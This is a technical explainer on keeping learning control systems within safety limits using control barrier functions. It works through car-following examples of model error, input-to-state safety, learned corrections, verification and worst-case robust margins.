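# Keeping a control system safe while it is still learning

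## The safety condition and what model error does to it

A control system measures what a machine is doing and, many times a second, computes commands for its motors, brakes or control surfaces. Most modern designs compute those commands using a model, a set of equations that predicts how the machine will respond. Safe learning control is the branch of control engineering that deals with machines whose model is partly wrong and improves as data come in. The model may be wrong when, for example, a robot arm lifts a load of unknown mass, a drone meets a crosswind, or a truck's brakes respond more slowly than its designers assumed. Correcting the model from measurements takes time, and the machine has to stay within its limits meanwhile.

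Engineers can do part of the learning before the system operates by fitting a model, or a correction to a model, to recorded data. This fitted component, called a pretrained module, is then used unchanged, so any error left in it is present during operation. The learning period is the time in operation when estimates are still changing and may be wrong.

Any claim that a system is safe while it is learning needs an exact definition of "within its limits". Much of the literature takes its definition from control barrier functions. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) put these functions into the form that later papers build on.

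### The safe set and the barrier function

The theory deals with control-affine systems, whose equation of motion is

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u.

Here x is the state, the list of numbers that describes the machine at one instant (positions, speeds, angles), and u is the control input. The function f gives the motion without any input, and g gives the effect of the input. "Affine" means that this effect is proportional to u, so doubling the braking force doubles its effect on the rate of change. Cars, robots and aircraft often fit this form at least approximately.

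The designer then chooses a function h of the state, called the barrier function, and defines the safe set as all x with h(x) at least 0. The function is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. A set is forward invariant if any state that starts in it stays in it at all later times. Taylor and Ames (2019), in *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, call a system safe with respect to a set exactly when the set is forward invariant. This definition has no tolerance, so leaving the set for even a tenth of a second counts as a violation.

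A car following another shows how this works. The leading car drives at a constant speed v_L. The gap between the cars is D metres, the following car's speed is v metres per second, and u is the acceleration that its controller commands. The model has two lines:

dD/dt = v_L − v,  dv/dt = u.

*Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) uses the barrier function h = D − 1.8v, where D is the gap in metres and v is the speed in metres per second. The 1.8 comes from the drivers' rule of keeping a gap in metres equal to half the speedometer reading in km/h. One metre per second is 3.6 km/h, and half of 3.6 is 1.8. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), the rule gives a gap of 36 m.

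It may seem odd that the speed appears in h at all, when the obvious danger is a small gap. But with h = D − 36 the rate of change would be v_L − v, and u would not appear in it. The brakes act on the speed, and only through the speed on the gap, so at any given instant no command could change how fast such an h is falling. Including the speed brings the input into the first derivative. (Constructions exist for functions that lack this property; they need more derivatives and more care.)

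The choice of h can also go wrong in subtler ways, because a safe set has to suit the dynamics as well as the specification. *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (Alan, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an inverted pendulum with limits on its angle and angular velocity. If the safe set is a plain ellipse in those two variables, the motor torque has no effect on dh/dt when the pendulum is momentarily still, and the requirement for a control barrier function fails where this happens on the edge of the ellipse. Adding a term with the product of angle and velocity tilts the ellipse and fixes the problem.

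### Why the barrier condition suffices when the model is exact

Earlier work required dh/dt to be at least zero everywhere. That keeps the state in the safe set, but it also makes every smaller level set a prison of its own: a car 80 m behind another at 20 m/s could never use up any of its 44 m of spare distance. Ames and colleagues relaxed the requirement to one that tightens only as the boundary comes near. In its simplest version this barrier condition reads

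dh/dt ≥ −γh,

with γ a positive constant in units of one per second. If γ is 1 per second, h may fall at up to 10 m/s when it stands at 10 m, at up to 1 m/s when it stands at 1 m, and not at all when it reaches zero.

A short calculation shows that this is enough. If dh/dt is at least −γh, then the product of h and e^(γt) never decreases, so

h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt).

The right-hand side shrinks towards zero and never crosses it. Ames and colleagues prove a more general version, in which any increasing function of h that passes through zero can replace γh. They use Nagumo's 1942 theorem that a set is forward invariant if the motion at its boundary never points outwards. They also prove a converse, that every closed and bounded set that is forward invariant satisfies a condition of this general kind, so the condition is essentially no stricter than forward invariance itself.

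The condition also drives the state back toward the safe set if it leaves. Outside the set, h is negative, so −γh is positive and the condition forces h to rise. The further out the state is, the faster h must rise.

### The safety filter

A barrier condition does not produce a controller. It sorts inputs into those that are acceptable at the current state and those that are not. By the chain rule,

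dh/dt = ∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x)u,

where ∇h is the gradient of h, the list of its slopes in each state variable. For a given state everything here except u is a known number, so the condition is a linear inequality in u. The safety filter uses this. It takes the input u_des that some other controller proposes and solves the following problem at each time step:

minimise ½‖u − u_des‖² subject to ∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x)u ≥ −γh(x).

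This is a quadratic program, one of the easiest kinds of optimisation problem to solve. Ames and colleagues mention controllers of this type that solve it 200 to 1,000 times a second on a walking robot and on scale-model cars. If the proposed input already satisfies the inequality, the filter leaves it unchanged; otherwise, the filter makes the smallest change that satisfies it. Any controller can propose the input, including a neural network with no proven properties.

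For the following car the inequality is v_L − v − 1.8u ≥ −γh, which one can solve for u by hand:

u ≤ (v_L − v + γh)/1.8.

The filter therefore applies the smaller of the cruise control's commanded acceleration and the limit on the right. Alan and colleagues used a rule of the same form on a full-size truck.

The constant γ determines when the filter intervenes. Suppose the car is closing at a steady 5 m/s. With γ = 1 per second, the filter starts to brake when h has fallen to 5 m, and the braking peaks at about 1.3 m/s². With γ = 0.2, it starts at 25 m and peaks at about 0.6 m/s². Both values keep h positive if the model is exact and the condition is feasible, meaning that some input within the actuator limits satisfies it. On a wet road, there may be no such input.

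### From model error to an error in dh/dt

Everything so far concerns the true dh/dt, but the filter can only compute the model's version of it. Let f̂ and ĝ stand for the model's functions and write the true motion as

dx/dt = f̂(x) + ĝ(x)u + e(x,u),

where the model error e is simply whatever the model leaves out. Applying the chain rule again gives

dh/dt = ∇h·f̂(x) + ∇h·ĝ(x)u + δ(x,u), with δ = ∇h·e.

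This is the decomposition in Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig (2022), in *Barrier Bayesian Linear Regression*. The filter guarantees that the first two terms together are at least −γh. What the machine actually obeys is

dh/dt ≥ −γh + δ.

The error e may have a dozen components, but δ is a single number at each instant, and only negative values of δ endanger the system. Several learning methods therefore estimate δ directly instead of identifying the full dynamics. An error bound is a number or interval claimed to limit the model error, either always or with a stated probability.

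The error δ may depend on the input. A slope in the road pushes the car regardless of how hard it brakes. But if the brakes deliver only nine tenths of the commanded deceleration, the error is a tenth of the command, so it is largest during hard braking, when the filter is most needed.

Now let the following car enter a 3% downhill slope that its model omits. Gravity adds d = 0.3 m/s² of acceleration, so that dv/dt = u + d. Because h contains −1.8v, the error in its rate of change is δ = −1.8d = −0.54 m/s. Suppose the cruise control keeps asking for more speed than the filter allows. The filter is then active, it holds the model's dh/dt at exactly −γh, and the truth is

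dh/dt = −γh − 1.8d.

The solution is h(t) = (h(0) + 1.8d/γ)e^(−γt) − 1.8d/γ. The exponential dies away and leaves

h = −1.8d/γ.

For γ = 1 per second that is −0.54 m, and for γ = 0.2 it is −2.7 m. At a shared speed of 20 m/s, the gap therefore settles at 35.46 m or 33.3 m, short of the required 36 m. A car that starts 1 m inside the boundary crosses it after about 1.0 s with the larger γ and 1.6 s with the smaller, and then stays outside. In the filter's own equations, the barrier condition holds the whole time.

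h stops falling and settles because of the restoring effect outside the safe set. At h = −0.54 m with γ = 1, the filter commands enough braking that h would rise at 0.54 m/s on a level road, and the slope exactly cancels that rise. A larger γ strengthens the restoring effect and reduces the violation, but it also makes the braking later and harder, as in the case of the car closing at 5 m/s. In simulations that varied γ from 1 to 10 per second and the grade from 10% to 40%, Xu and colleagues also found that a larger γ reduced the violation and increased the braking force.

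On a 3% uphill slope, the car would be 0.54 m inside the safe set, which is safe but farther back than necessary. A designer who does not know whether the road slopes up or down has to prepare for a downhill slope, so the car will also stay somewhat farther back than necessary on level roads. Conservatism is the safe operation that a filter forbids because it guards against errors that are not present.

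### Input-to-state safety

The argument also holds when the slope varies. If δ never falls below −δ_max, then h, starting from zero or above, never falls below −δ_max/γ. The filter still keeps a set forward invariant, but that set is larger than the one the designer specified.

Kolathaya and Ames (2018) generalized this in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*. They call a safe set input-to-state safe if, for disturbances up to some size, a slightly larger set is forward invariant, with an enlargement that depends on the size of the disturbance and vanishes with it. For the linear condition used here, the enlargement is the error's effect on dh/dt divided by the rate γ, which reproduces the car's −1.8d/γ. Engineers had long allowed for such effects by adding a buffer to the limits, but according to Kolathaya and Ames, they had lacked a way to estimate how big the buffer must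 be.

The estimate is very good in the case that Xu and colleagues simulated, with γ = 5 per second and a grade that swung between plus and minus 10% over a 20-second cycle. The formula allows h to fall to −0.3532 m, and in the simulation h stayed above −0.3525 m. The two values are close because the filter responds within a fraction of a second, which gives it ample time to settle as the slope slowly changes.

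The bound has to be on δ itself, because a small disturbance at the input can still produce a large δ. Kolathaya and Ames give the example dx/dt = −x + x²u with the limit x ≤ 2. The controller u = 0 is safe because x then decays toward zero. But if a constant disturbance of 1 is added to the input, a state that starts at x = 2 grows without limit. The disturbance is multiplied by x², so its effect on dh/dt grows with x and overwhelms the restoring term −x. In the car example the multiplier is always 1.8, so the effect does not grow this way.

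Their remedy adds to the controller a term proportional to the input's effect on h, so that the controller responds most strongly where a disturbance could lower h most. In the example this means u = −x², which gives dh/dt ≥ −h − d²/4. With the same disturbance of 1, x then cannot exceed 2.25.

δ can be large on real hardware. In 2022, Alan and colleagues tested a barrier-function filter on a full-size tractor unit without a trailer, which followed a recorded lead vehicle that braked hard from 16 m/s. The filter kept the required distance in simulation with the exact model but consistently failed to do so on the road. In the model, the truck delivers whatever acceleration the filter commands, but the real engine and brakes responded late. The difference between commanded and actual acceleration reached about 4 m/s², more than ten times the effect of the road's 3% slope.

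The team then added a term like that of Kolathaya and Ames, with two tuning constants, and drove three runs with each of nine settings. Five settings kept h at or above zero. One of them increased the following distance from 25 m to about 50 m, while the better ones added only 4 to 5 m. The proven bounds were much weaker than the measured results. For the team's main setting, the bound was h ≥ −4.38 m, but the lowest measured value was +0.35 m. For some other settings the bound was below −100 m, which is too weak to be useful in practice. The theorem covers only the larger set, so the evidence that the redesigned filter held the original limit comes from a handful of runs with a single braking profile.

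*Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (Kamaldar, 2026) still starts from the same observation that if the parameters are wrong, the input the filter calculates as safe may drive the system out of the safe set.

### Three claims about safety

If model error causes the violation, the natural response is to learn the error and subtract it. Papers and product descriptions then call the result "safe", but they use the word to make at least three different claims.

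"Safe after training" means that the barrier condition holds once the learned model is accurate. A machine can meet this definition and still break its limits during training. Suppose the car starts on the boundary of the safe set, on the same downhill slope, and the filter uses the current estimate of the slope, whose error shrinks smoothly by a factor of e every 5 seconds. With γ = 1 per second, h drops to −0.36 m after about 2 seconds and then slowly returns towards zero. With γ = 0.2 per second, it drops to about −1 m after 5 seconds. In both cases the estimate eventually becomes accurate and the correct gap returns, but h is negative throughout the learning period.

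Classical adaptive control does not solve this problem. It has long had proofs that cover the period when estimates are changing, but those proofs concern stability. Taylor and Ames point out that the proofs describe the state and the estimation error jointly, and allow the state to grow large before it settles as long as the estimation error diminishes. That may be acceptable for a machine with plenty of room around it, but it is of little use to one that is 1 m from a wall.

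"Safe on average" describes many moments or runs taken together. On a rolling road whose grade swings slowly between 3% up and 3% down, the car's level-road model is right on average and h averages zero, but the car is in violation half the time.

Many learning methods offer stronger claims than this, with a stated probability, but the reader has to ask what the probability refers to. The coverage of an error bound is the fraction of times that it contains the true model error. If coverage is 99.9% for each use of the bound, and the filter uses the bound 100 times a second, the bound fails once every ten seconds on average. Most of those failures will do no harm, because the state is far from the boundary or the failure lasts only an instant. But coverage is not the probability of completing a journey without a violation, which cannot be calculated from coverage without knowing how the failures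 cluster.

"Safe at every moment of the learning period" means that h(x(t)) is at least 0 from the instant the system is switched on, however the estimates change. This is the forward invariance defined above, applied while the system is learning. Data alone cannot guarantee it, because at the first instant there are no data from the new conditions. Some assumption about the error must therefore hold beforehand. Taylor and Ames make an assumption about how wrong the initial parameter estimates can be, and Brunke and colleagues assume a known bound on the difference between model and reality.

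In 2022, Brunke and colleagues found this last claim missing. Among the alternatives to learning, designing for the worst-case error was typically too conservative, and adapting parameters during operation often required knowing the form of the unknown dynamics in advance. Learning removed the need for a known form, but, in their words, "current learning-based approaches do not guarantee safety while learning the CBF condition" (CBF stands for control barrier function), or do so only by assumption. Most of that work assumed that the learned component had been sufficiently trained before deployment. They traced the gap to learned approximations, which typically come without a lower bound that could be used in the safety proof. The training data also contain errors, because dh/dt has to be computed by numerically differentiating noisy measurements, and there may be too few data. Brunke and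 colleagues proposed an online method for closing the gap.

Four years later, Kamaldar still describes the problem in similar terms for designs in which the estimator runs separately from the safety filter. Such an estimator reduces the overall prediction error without accounting for where the boundary is. If the error is large while the state is close to the boundary, the system can violate the safety condition before the estimate converges.

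## Training on collected data before deployment

Engineers can reduce the danger from early estimates by doing as much of the learning as possible before the machine operates. They record the machine on a test track, in a wind tunnel or in simulation and fit a pretrained module to the recordings. The machine's safety then depends on the module's remaining error in the states and conditions the machine encounters in operation, and a low error on the recordings is weak evidence that this error is also low.

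### What engineers pretrain

The broadest option is to learn a model of the full dynamics, f̂ and ĝ. For the car, this model would predict acceleration from the speed and the command. It is useful for planning as well as safety, but it needs enough data to be accurate in every state variable. A learned correction to dh/dt is narrower, because it estimates only δ. Engineers can also train the barrier function itself, which helps when nobody can write down a set that the machine can stay in, given its actuator limits.

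A guarantee for a dynamics model or a correction requires a bound on the remaining error at every state and input that occurs once the filter is using the module. A learned barrier function h must be negative at every forbidden state. Wherever h is at least 0, some input within the actuator limits must also satisfy the barrier condition on the real machine. These conditions cover whole regions of states, while a recording contains a finite number of points.

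### Learning the correction in episodes

Taylor, Singletary and colleagues (2019), in *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions*, gave a procedure for learning the correction to dh/dt. They split the error into a part that does not depend on the input and a part proportional to it:

δ(x,u) = b(x) + a(x)u.

For the car, a 3% downhill slope gives b = −0.54 m/s. Brakes that deliver nine tenths of the command give a = 0.18 s, so a command of −5 m/s² produces a further error of −0.9 m/s. The procedure fits one neural network to a and another to b:

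1. Run the machine for a fixed time from a randomly chosen starting state and record the states and inputs. The first run uses the ordinary safety filter with the uncorrected model.
2. Compute h at each recorded state, and take the differences between successive values to estimate the true dh/dt.
3. Add the new samples to all earlier ones. Fit the networks so that the model's dh/dt, plus the estimates of b and a·u, matches the measured dh/dt as closely as possible on average.
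4. Put the corrected dh/dt into the filter's inequality. The filter is still a quadratic program, because the correction is also linear in u.
5. Apply a weighted mix of the two filters' outputs, with weight w on the corrected filter and 1 − w on the original. Go back to step 1, and raise w towards 1 over the episodes.

Ordinary regression assumes that the samples are independent and come from the same distribution as the cases to be predicted. Here, each state depends on the one before, and the corrected filter takes the machine to states that the original filter never reached. The repetition addresses this problem and is borrowed from DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), an algorithm that trains a controller to imitate an expert and keeps adding data from the states that the controller itself reaches.

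The weights w are a matter of judgement, and they limit how much the behaviour can change between episodes. The mix also keeps part of the original violation. If the networks have learned the car's 3% slope perfectly, the corrected filter commands 0.3 m/s² less acceleration than the original, and the mix commands 0.3w m/s² less. For γ = 1 per second, h then settles at −0.54(1 − w) m, so with w = 0.5 the car still ends up 0.27 m outside the safe set.

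Taylor and colleagues assume that a barrier function valid for the model is also valid for the real machine, which is reasonable if the real actuators can do what the model's actuators can. They do not prove that the episodes converge to a correct estimate. *Episodic Learning with Control Lyapunov Functions for Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2019), which introduced the approach for stability rather than safety, left that proof to future work.

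### The Segway experiment

The team tested the method on a Segway, a two-wheeled platform that falls over unless its motor balances it. The model has four states (horizontal position, velocity, pitch angle and pitch rate) and one input, the motor voltage. In simulation, the barrier function h was meant to keep the pitch angle and pitch rate within an ellipse around the balance point. When the team changed the simulated machine's mass and electrical parameters by up to 15% without updating the filter's model, h fell below zero twice. The team then ran ten episodes from varied starting states. Each network had one hidden layer of 200 units, and the weight w grew linearly. With the resulting filter, h stayed above zero.

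On the real Segway, the barrier function limited only the pitch rate. When the filter used the model alone, h fell below zero at about 3 s as the controller tried to follow a velocity profile. The team recorded three runs of this profile, trained networks with two hidden layers of 50 units each, and added the correction with w = 1. With the correction, h stayed above zero on the same profile.

Taylor and colleagues do not list the values of h for each episode, but the early hardware episodes almost certainly left the safe set, because the three recorded runs used the same profile and uncorrected filter that had produced the violation. The simulated episodes also began with the uncorrected filter. The result is what the previous section called "safe after training". That is acceptable for a Segway in a laboratory, where somebody can catch it, but not for an aircraft that has to collect its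 data in flight.

The team also did not repeat the learning cycle in the hardware test. They collected one batch of data under the old filter, fitted the networks once and gave the correction full weight. The test shows that a correction can remove a violation on the manoeuvre used to train it, but not that further episodes would deal with the new states the system reaches under a corrected filter.

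### Projection-to-state safety

A follow-up relates the remaining error to the size of the violation. Taylor, Singletary and colleagues (2020), in *A Control Barrier Perspective on Episodic Learning via Projection-to-State Safety*, adapt input-to-state safety for this purpose. In their version, projection-to-state safety, the enlargement of the safe set depends on the largest value of |δ| instead of on the disturbance in the equations of motion. This suits the method, because δ is the quantity that the networks predict. With the estimates b̂ and â installed, the remaining error is

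δ(x) = [b(x) − b̂(x)] + [a(x) − â(x)]k(x),

where k(x) is the input that the corrected filter applies at state x. If |δ| is at most δ_max at every state, and the filter always finds an input that satisfies the corrected condition, the earlier bound h ≥ −δ_max/γ applies. Halving the largest prediction error therefore halves the largest possible violation.

The theorem takes the bound δ_max as given. This bound has to hold at every state for the input that the new filter produces there. Each retraining changes that input, so a bound measured under one filter may not hold under the next.

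In the accompanying Segway tests, Taylor and colleagues computed δ_max after the run, from the largest error in that trajectory. Learning reduced this error and so raised the lower bound on h, both on the hardware and in a simulation with input delay and sensor noise. But the bound could hardly have failed on the run that supplied δ_max, because h ≥ −δ_max/γ follows by calculus if |δ| never exceeds δ_max, whatever the networks have learned. The theorem guarantees the same bound on the next run only if the error stays within the same limit. The team lists data-driven estimates of the worst-case error as future work.

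### Training the filter's settings

Some designs leave the dynamics model unchanged and train a different part of the filter. *BarrierNet* (Xiao, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) describes a neural network whose last layer is a safety filter. The earlier layers supply a proposed input and a positive number p that replaces γ in the barrier condition. During training, the software computes how the filter's output depends on both and adjusts the network until the filtered output imitates an expert controller.

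In this arrangement, the guarantee does not depend on the network's accuracy. The barrier condition works for any positive γ, so the filter still prevents a violation when the network is badly trained, though the car may be slow or jerky. The proof requires that p vary smoothly enough with the network's inputs and that the filter have the exact dynamics.

One test simulated merging traffic and used the same 1.8-second rule as the car example. Computing the optimal manoeuvre took about 30 seconds, while the trained network needed less than a hundredth of a second. The team trained ten models with the BarrierNet filter layer and ten without it. When the expert drove right at the limit, the time gap with BarrierNet fell below 1.8 seconds, because the filter acts at discrete instants and h changes in between. With a more cautious expert, all ten BarrierNet models kept to the limit. Results for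 the ordinary networks varied from model to model and included violations.

Model error affects this design as it does any other filter, and training can make the effect worse. In the merging test, p fell when the barrier condition became active. On the 3% slope, h settles at −0.54/p metres, so a lower p makes h more negative. At p = 0.2 per second, h settles at −2.7 m, the same as with a fixed γ of 0.2. Training with an exact model does not discourage such low values of p.

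### Training the barrier function itself

Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*, obtained h from reinforcement learning, in which software improves a controller by trial and error to collect more reward. The controller receives a reward of 1 for each time step without a violation, and a violation ends the attempt. The value of a state is the total future reward available from it, with each step's reward counting 1% less than the one before. A state from which the system can stay safe forever has a value of 100. If a violation within ten steps is unavoidable, the value is at most 9.6. Subtracting a threshold between the two, such as 50, from the value gives an h that is positive at the safe states and negative at those where a violation is unavoidable that soon.

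The gap between 9.6 and 100 is wide enough that, with a suitable threshold, the paper's theorem holds with errors of up to about 45 in the learned value. However, the error has to stay within that limit at every state, and training does not establish that it does.

The team tested the method on CartPole, a standard simulated task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. They checked whether the learned barrier function met both requirements at sampled states. A controller from an ordinary network averaged 493 out of 500 for balancing the pole, but its barrier function met the requirements at only 48% of the sampled states. Restricting the network's output to the possible range of values raised the share to 75%, and additional training on known unsafe states raised it further. A controller that balances well spends nearly all its time in a small part of the state space, so its score gives little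 information about the barrier function elsewhere.

### How pretrained modules fail in service

Now give the following car a correction trained on flat roads. In testing, the remaining error in acceleration never exceeded 0.05 m/s², and the designer builds this bound into the filter. The filter then keeps the predicted dh/dt at least 1.8 × 0.05 = 0.09 m/s above the usual minimum. On a flat road with no error, the car settles 0.09 m inside the safe set. On the 3% downhill slope the error is 0.3 m/s², six times the claimed bound, and

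dh/dt = −γh + 0.09 − 0.54.

For γ = 1 per second, h settles at −0.45 m, and for γ = 0.2 per second, it settles at −2.25 m. With γ = 1, the correction and its error bound improve on the uncorrected filter by 9 cm.

To find out what went wrong, an engineer needs a log of the residual, which is the measured dh/dt minus the predicted dh/dt. Several faults can make the residual large, and they need different repairs.

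**States and inputs missing from the data.** A corrected filter brakes at different times and with different force than the filter that produced the training data. Suppose every recorded braking manoeuvre used a command of −1 m/s², and the brakes delivered nine tenths of it. A constant error of 0.1 m/s² and an error of 10% of the command fit these data equally well. At a command of −6 m/s², the constant correction still adds 0.1 m/s², while the true error is 0.6 m/s². This 0.5 m/s² difference lowers dh/dt by 0.9 m/s during hard braking. In the log, this fault appears as a residual that is small near the training samples and grows with distance from them. The distance has to include the input as well as the state, because the speed and gap may match the training data even when the command does not. More episodes can help if the machine can safely make the new manoeuvres.

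**Noisy derivative labels.** Suppose each value of h has a random error of 5 cm and the recorder takes 100 samples a second. Dividing the difference between neighbouring samples by 0.01 s gives dh/dt with a random error of about 7 m/s, thirteen times the effect of the slope. Taking differences over a full second reduces the error to 0.07 m/s, but each label is then an average over that second, and a short burst of braking almost disappears from the data. Noise appears in the log as a residual that keeps changing sign and shrinks when the engineer takes differences over a longer interval. Too much smoothing appears as a spike in the residual at every sharp change in the command. An error in the dynamics that lasts several seconds remains in the residual with either interval.

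**Training gives no error bound away from the data.** Training minimises the average error, but safety depends on the error at each individual state. If hard braking makes up 1% of a recording, a network that is wrong by 5 m/s² during hard braking and exact everywhere else has an average error of only 0.05 m/s². For inputs outside the data, the network still returns a number, with no sign that it is a guess. The log then shows an average residual that matches the test report, but some individual residuals far above the claimed bound. Engineers can also train several copies of the network from different random starting weights and replay the log through all of them. Large disagreement between the copies is a warning, but agreement does not provide a bound, because all the copies can share the same error.

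**The machine or its surroundings can change** after the training data are collected, as with the car on the slope. The car's model uses the gap, the speeds and the command, but not the gradient of the road, so every sample on the hill can match a training sample exactly, and a check for unfamiliar states would find nothing. After such a change, the log shows a residual of constant sign at familiar states, starting at an identifiable time or place. For the car, the residual is −0.54 m/s from the start of the descent. On a truck, the shift might begin when it takes on a load or when a workshop replaces the brakes. Further training on the old data cannot correct the shift.

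**Verification with the wrong model.** Suppose an analyst proves that the car can stay in the safe set at closing speeds of up to 10 m/s, with brakes that reach 6 m/s². At the boundary, the filter needs a deceleration equal to the closing speed divided by 1.8 s. At 10 m/s this is 5.6 m/s², which the brakes can deliver, so the proof is correct. On a wet road where the brakes reach only 3 m/s², the car can stay in the set only at closing speeds up to 5.4 m/s. If the filter still uses the dry-road limit, it keeps finding a solution, but the measured deceleration stays at 3 m/s² even when the filter commands more. If the filter uses the wet-road limit, the optimisation has no solution at some states that the proof classed as safe. Either pattern shows that the analyst needs a new proof with the correct limits.

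### Training across more conditions

The obvious fix for a correction learned on flat roads is to train on hills as well. *Domain Adaptive Safety Filters via Deep Operator Learning* (Manda, Chen and Fazlyab, 2024) addresses the problem that a barrier function learned in one environment may be invalid in another. It trains a network on many combinations of the system's state and a description of the environment, such as the positions and sizes of obstacles. The network then produces a barrier function for each environment without retraining. The team demonstrated this in simulations with moving obstacles.

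The construction guarantees that the learned safe set never includes the forbidden states, because the network can only subtract from a function that is already negative there. A barrier function also requires a suitable input to exist at every state in the set, which training encourages but does not guarantee. The method also needs a measurement of whatever changes. A car without a gradient sensor, for example, would have nothing to feed into the network.

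*Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* (2022) deals with wind conditions that the drone does not measure directly. The method relies on the observation that a drone's aerodynamics share a common structure across winds, and that a few numbers describe how each wind differs. A neural network learns the common structure from 12 minutes of flight data. The network then stays fixed, and during flight the controller adjusts only the coefficients that combine the network's outputs.

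A similar design for the car might use one pattern for a constant push and another proportional to the brake command, with coefficients representing the gradient and the brake strength. The design would cover a hill steeper than any in the training data, because only the gradient coefficient would change, but not brakes that respond late, since neither pattern can represent a delay.

In wind-tunnel tests at up to 43.6 km/h, the drone followed its path with substantially smaller errors than under leading nonlinear and adaptive controllers. This is strong evidence that a small amount of varied data can improve control substantially. However, the accompanying theory concerns stability, so it does not by itself guarantee that h stays at or above 0 while the coefficients are still changing. Classical adaptive control has the same limitation.

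### Formal verification

Formal verification proves that the barrier condition holds across whole regions, instead of checking it only at sampled states. A typical program divides the safe set into small boxes. For each box, it computes limits on the learned function, its slopes and the dynamics, then tests the condition against the worst combination. If the test fails, the program splits the box and tries again. A completed proof rules out the kind of gap that Tan and colleagues found between their samples and a good score, but the number of boxes grows rapidly with the number of state variables.

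*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) uses verification to correct a controller. The original controller assigns an action to each region of the state space, and the repair can keep that action or replace it with one from a finite list. Because the exact set of reachable states generally can't be computed for continuous motion, the method computes sets that are certain to contain every state the model can reach. A repair is certified only if the resulting controller passes the safety check.

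These proofs still apply only to a model. If the model includes a range of slopes or brake strengths, the proof holds throughout that range, but it does not cover roads steeper than those included. Widening the range makes a proof harder to find.

### Repairing an approximate barrier during operation

When conditions change after deployment, it may be possible to repair the barrier function while the system is running. Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues (2026) do this in *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, which computes the states from which a system can avoid failure despite the worst allowed disturbance. This calculation is usually too slow to run during operation, so they shorten it by starting from an existing barrier function that is nearly right, such as one produced by a neural network.

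The computer stores h on a grid of states. At each grid point, it finds r(x), the highest dh/dt that an allowed input can achieve against the worst allowed disturbance, and updates the value as follows:

h_new(x) = min{ℓ(x), h(x) + Δ·r(x)}.

Here Δ is a short time step, and ℓ is a function that is negative exactly at the forbidden states. The stored value drops wherever even the best input lets h fall. Repeated updates spread these drops to neighbouring states, until the states from which failure is unavoidable have negative values. If the values stop changing, they form a valid barrier function for the model and the assumed disturbance. There is no guarantee of how long this takes.

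An intermediate function may wrongly classify unsafe states as safe. A more cautious version therefore only lowers the function's values until it reaches a valid safe set, and then lets the set grow. Another version, HJ-Patch, saves time by updating only points near the set's boundary.

In one hardware test, a quadcopter flew through a narrow passage with a fan blowing across it. It started with a learned barrier function that covered a small region around its hovering position. When the repair method included information about the wind, the quadcopter got through in 9 of 10 trials. Without that information, the wind pushed it into the wall every time. In another test, a second obstacle came into view only after the quadcopter had passed the first. The quadcopter avoided the second obstacle in all 10 trials with a repair, which took under 2 seconds, and hit it in all 10 trials without one.

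Both groups in these comparisons used the same repair algorithm, but only one received information about the change. The results therefore show how much that information helps, but not whether the method beats a filter designed for the wind from the start. The information was also easy to obtain in these experiments, because a motion-capture system tracked the drone, a simulated sensor reported the wind, and the team had already fitted the disturbance bounds for different fan speeds.

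The cautious version never increases the number of states wrongly marked as safe, as long as conditions stay the same between changes. Tonkens and colleagues note that this does not guarantee the machine's safety during the transition, because it may already be in one of those states when the wind rises or an obstacle appears. The method also needs an accurate dynamics model with bounded disturbances, and the online tests covered systems with at most four state variables. For the car on the hill, somebody would still have to supply the bound of 0.3 m/s². With the flat-road bound of 0.05 m/s², the calculation could converge and still produce a barrier function that is wrong for the hill.

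## Designing for the worst-case model error

A controller does not have to learn the slope of the road if its designer knows a reliable limit on that slope. If the road never rises or falls by more than 10%, gravity changes the car's acceleration by at most about 1 m/s². A filter that always allows for this worst case keeps the car in the safe set on any such road from the start, without data from the new conditions. However, the method is conservative, because the car keeps the same allowance on level and uphill roads, where gravity does not push it forward.

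### The robust barrier condition

Suppose δ never falls below −δ_max. The robust barrier condition subtracts this largest possible harm from the predicted rate of change:

∇h·f̂(x) + ∇h·ĝ(x)u − δ_max ≥ −γh(x).

The filter now keeps the predicted rate at or above −γh + δ_max. The true rate is the predicted rate plus δ, so

dh/dt ≥ −γh + δ_max + δ ≥ −γh.

This is the ordinary barrier condition for the real machine, and h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt) follows as before. The argument uses no estimate, so it does not require one to converge. The error may jump, oscillate or depend on the input, provided it stays above −δ_max and some input within the actuator limits satisfies the tighter condition.

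When the bound is constant, −γh + δ_max equals −γ(h − δ_max/γ), so the robust filter is an ordinary filter for a smaller set, the states with h at least δ_max/γ. The set is shrunk in advance by the same amount that model error enlarges the set a filter keeps under input-to-state safety. *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (Alan, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) mentions that its own method can also start from a smaller set, chosen so that the enlarged set still fits inside the original one.

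For the car, an acceleration error of up to d_max changes dh/dt by up to 1.8d_max, and the filter's limit becomes

u ≤ (v_L − v + γh)/1.8 − d_max.

### What a fixed margin costs

Let the bound be 1 m/s² and put the car on the 3% downhill slope, where the true error is 0.3 m/s². While the filter is active,

dh/dt = −γh + 1.8 − 0.54,

and h settles at 1.26/γ. The car stays 1.26 m further back than the limit for γ = 1 per second, and 6.3 m further back for γ = 0.2. At 20 m/s that makes a gap of 37.26 m or 42.3 m where 36 m would do. On a level road the distances grow to 1.8 m and 9 m, and on a 3% uphill slope to 2.34 m and 11.7 m. The cost is highest where the road helps the brakes.

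A larger γ reduces the standing gap but delays the intervention. The table gives the extra gap on the 3% downhill slope. Its last two columns describe a car that closes at 5 m/s on a level road while the cruise control commands no acceleration.

| γ (per second) | Extra gap, 3% downhill | h when braking starts | Peak braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6.3 m | 34 m | 0.6 m/s² |
| 0.5 | 2.5 m | 13.6 m | 1.0 m/s² |
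| 1 | 1.26 m | 6.8 m | 1.3 m/s² |
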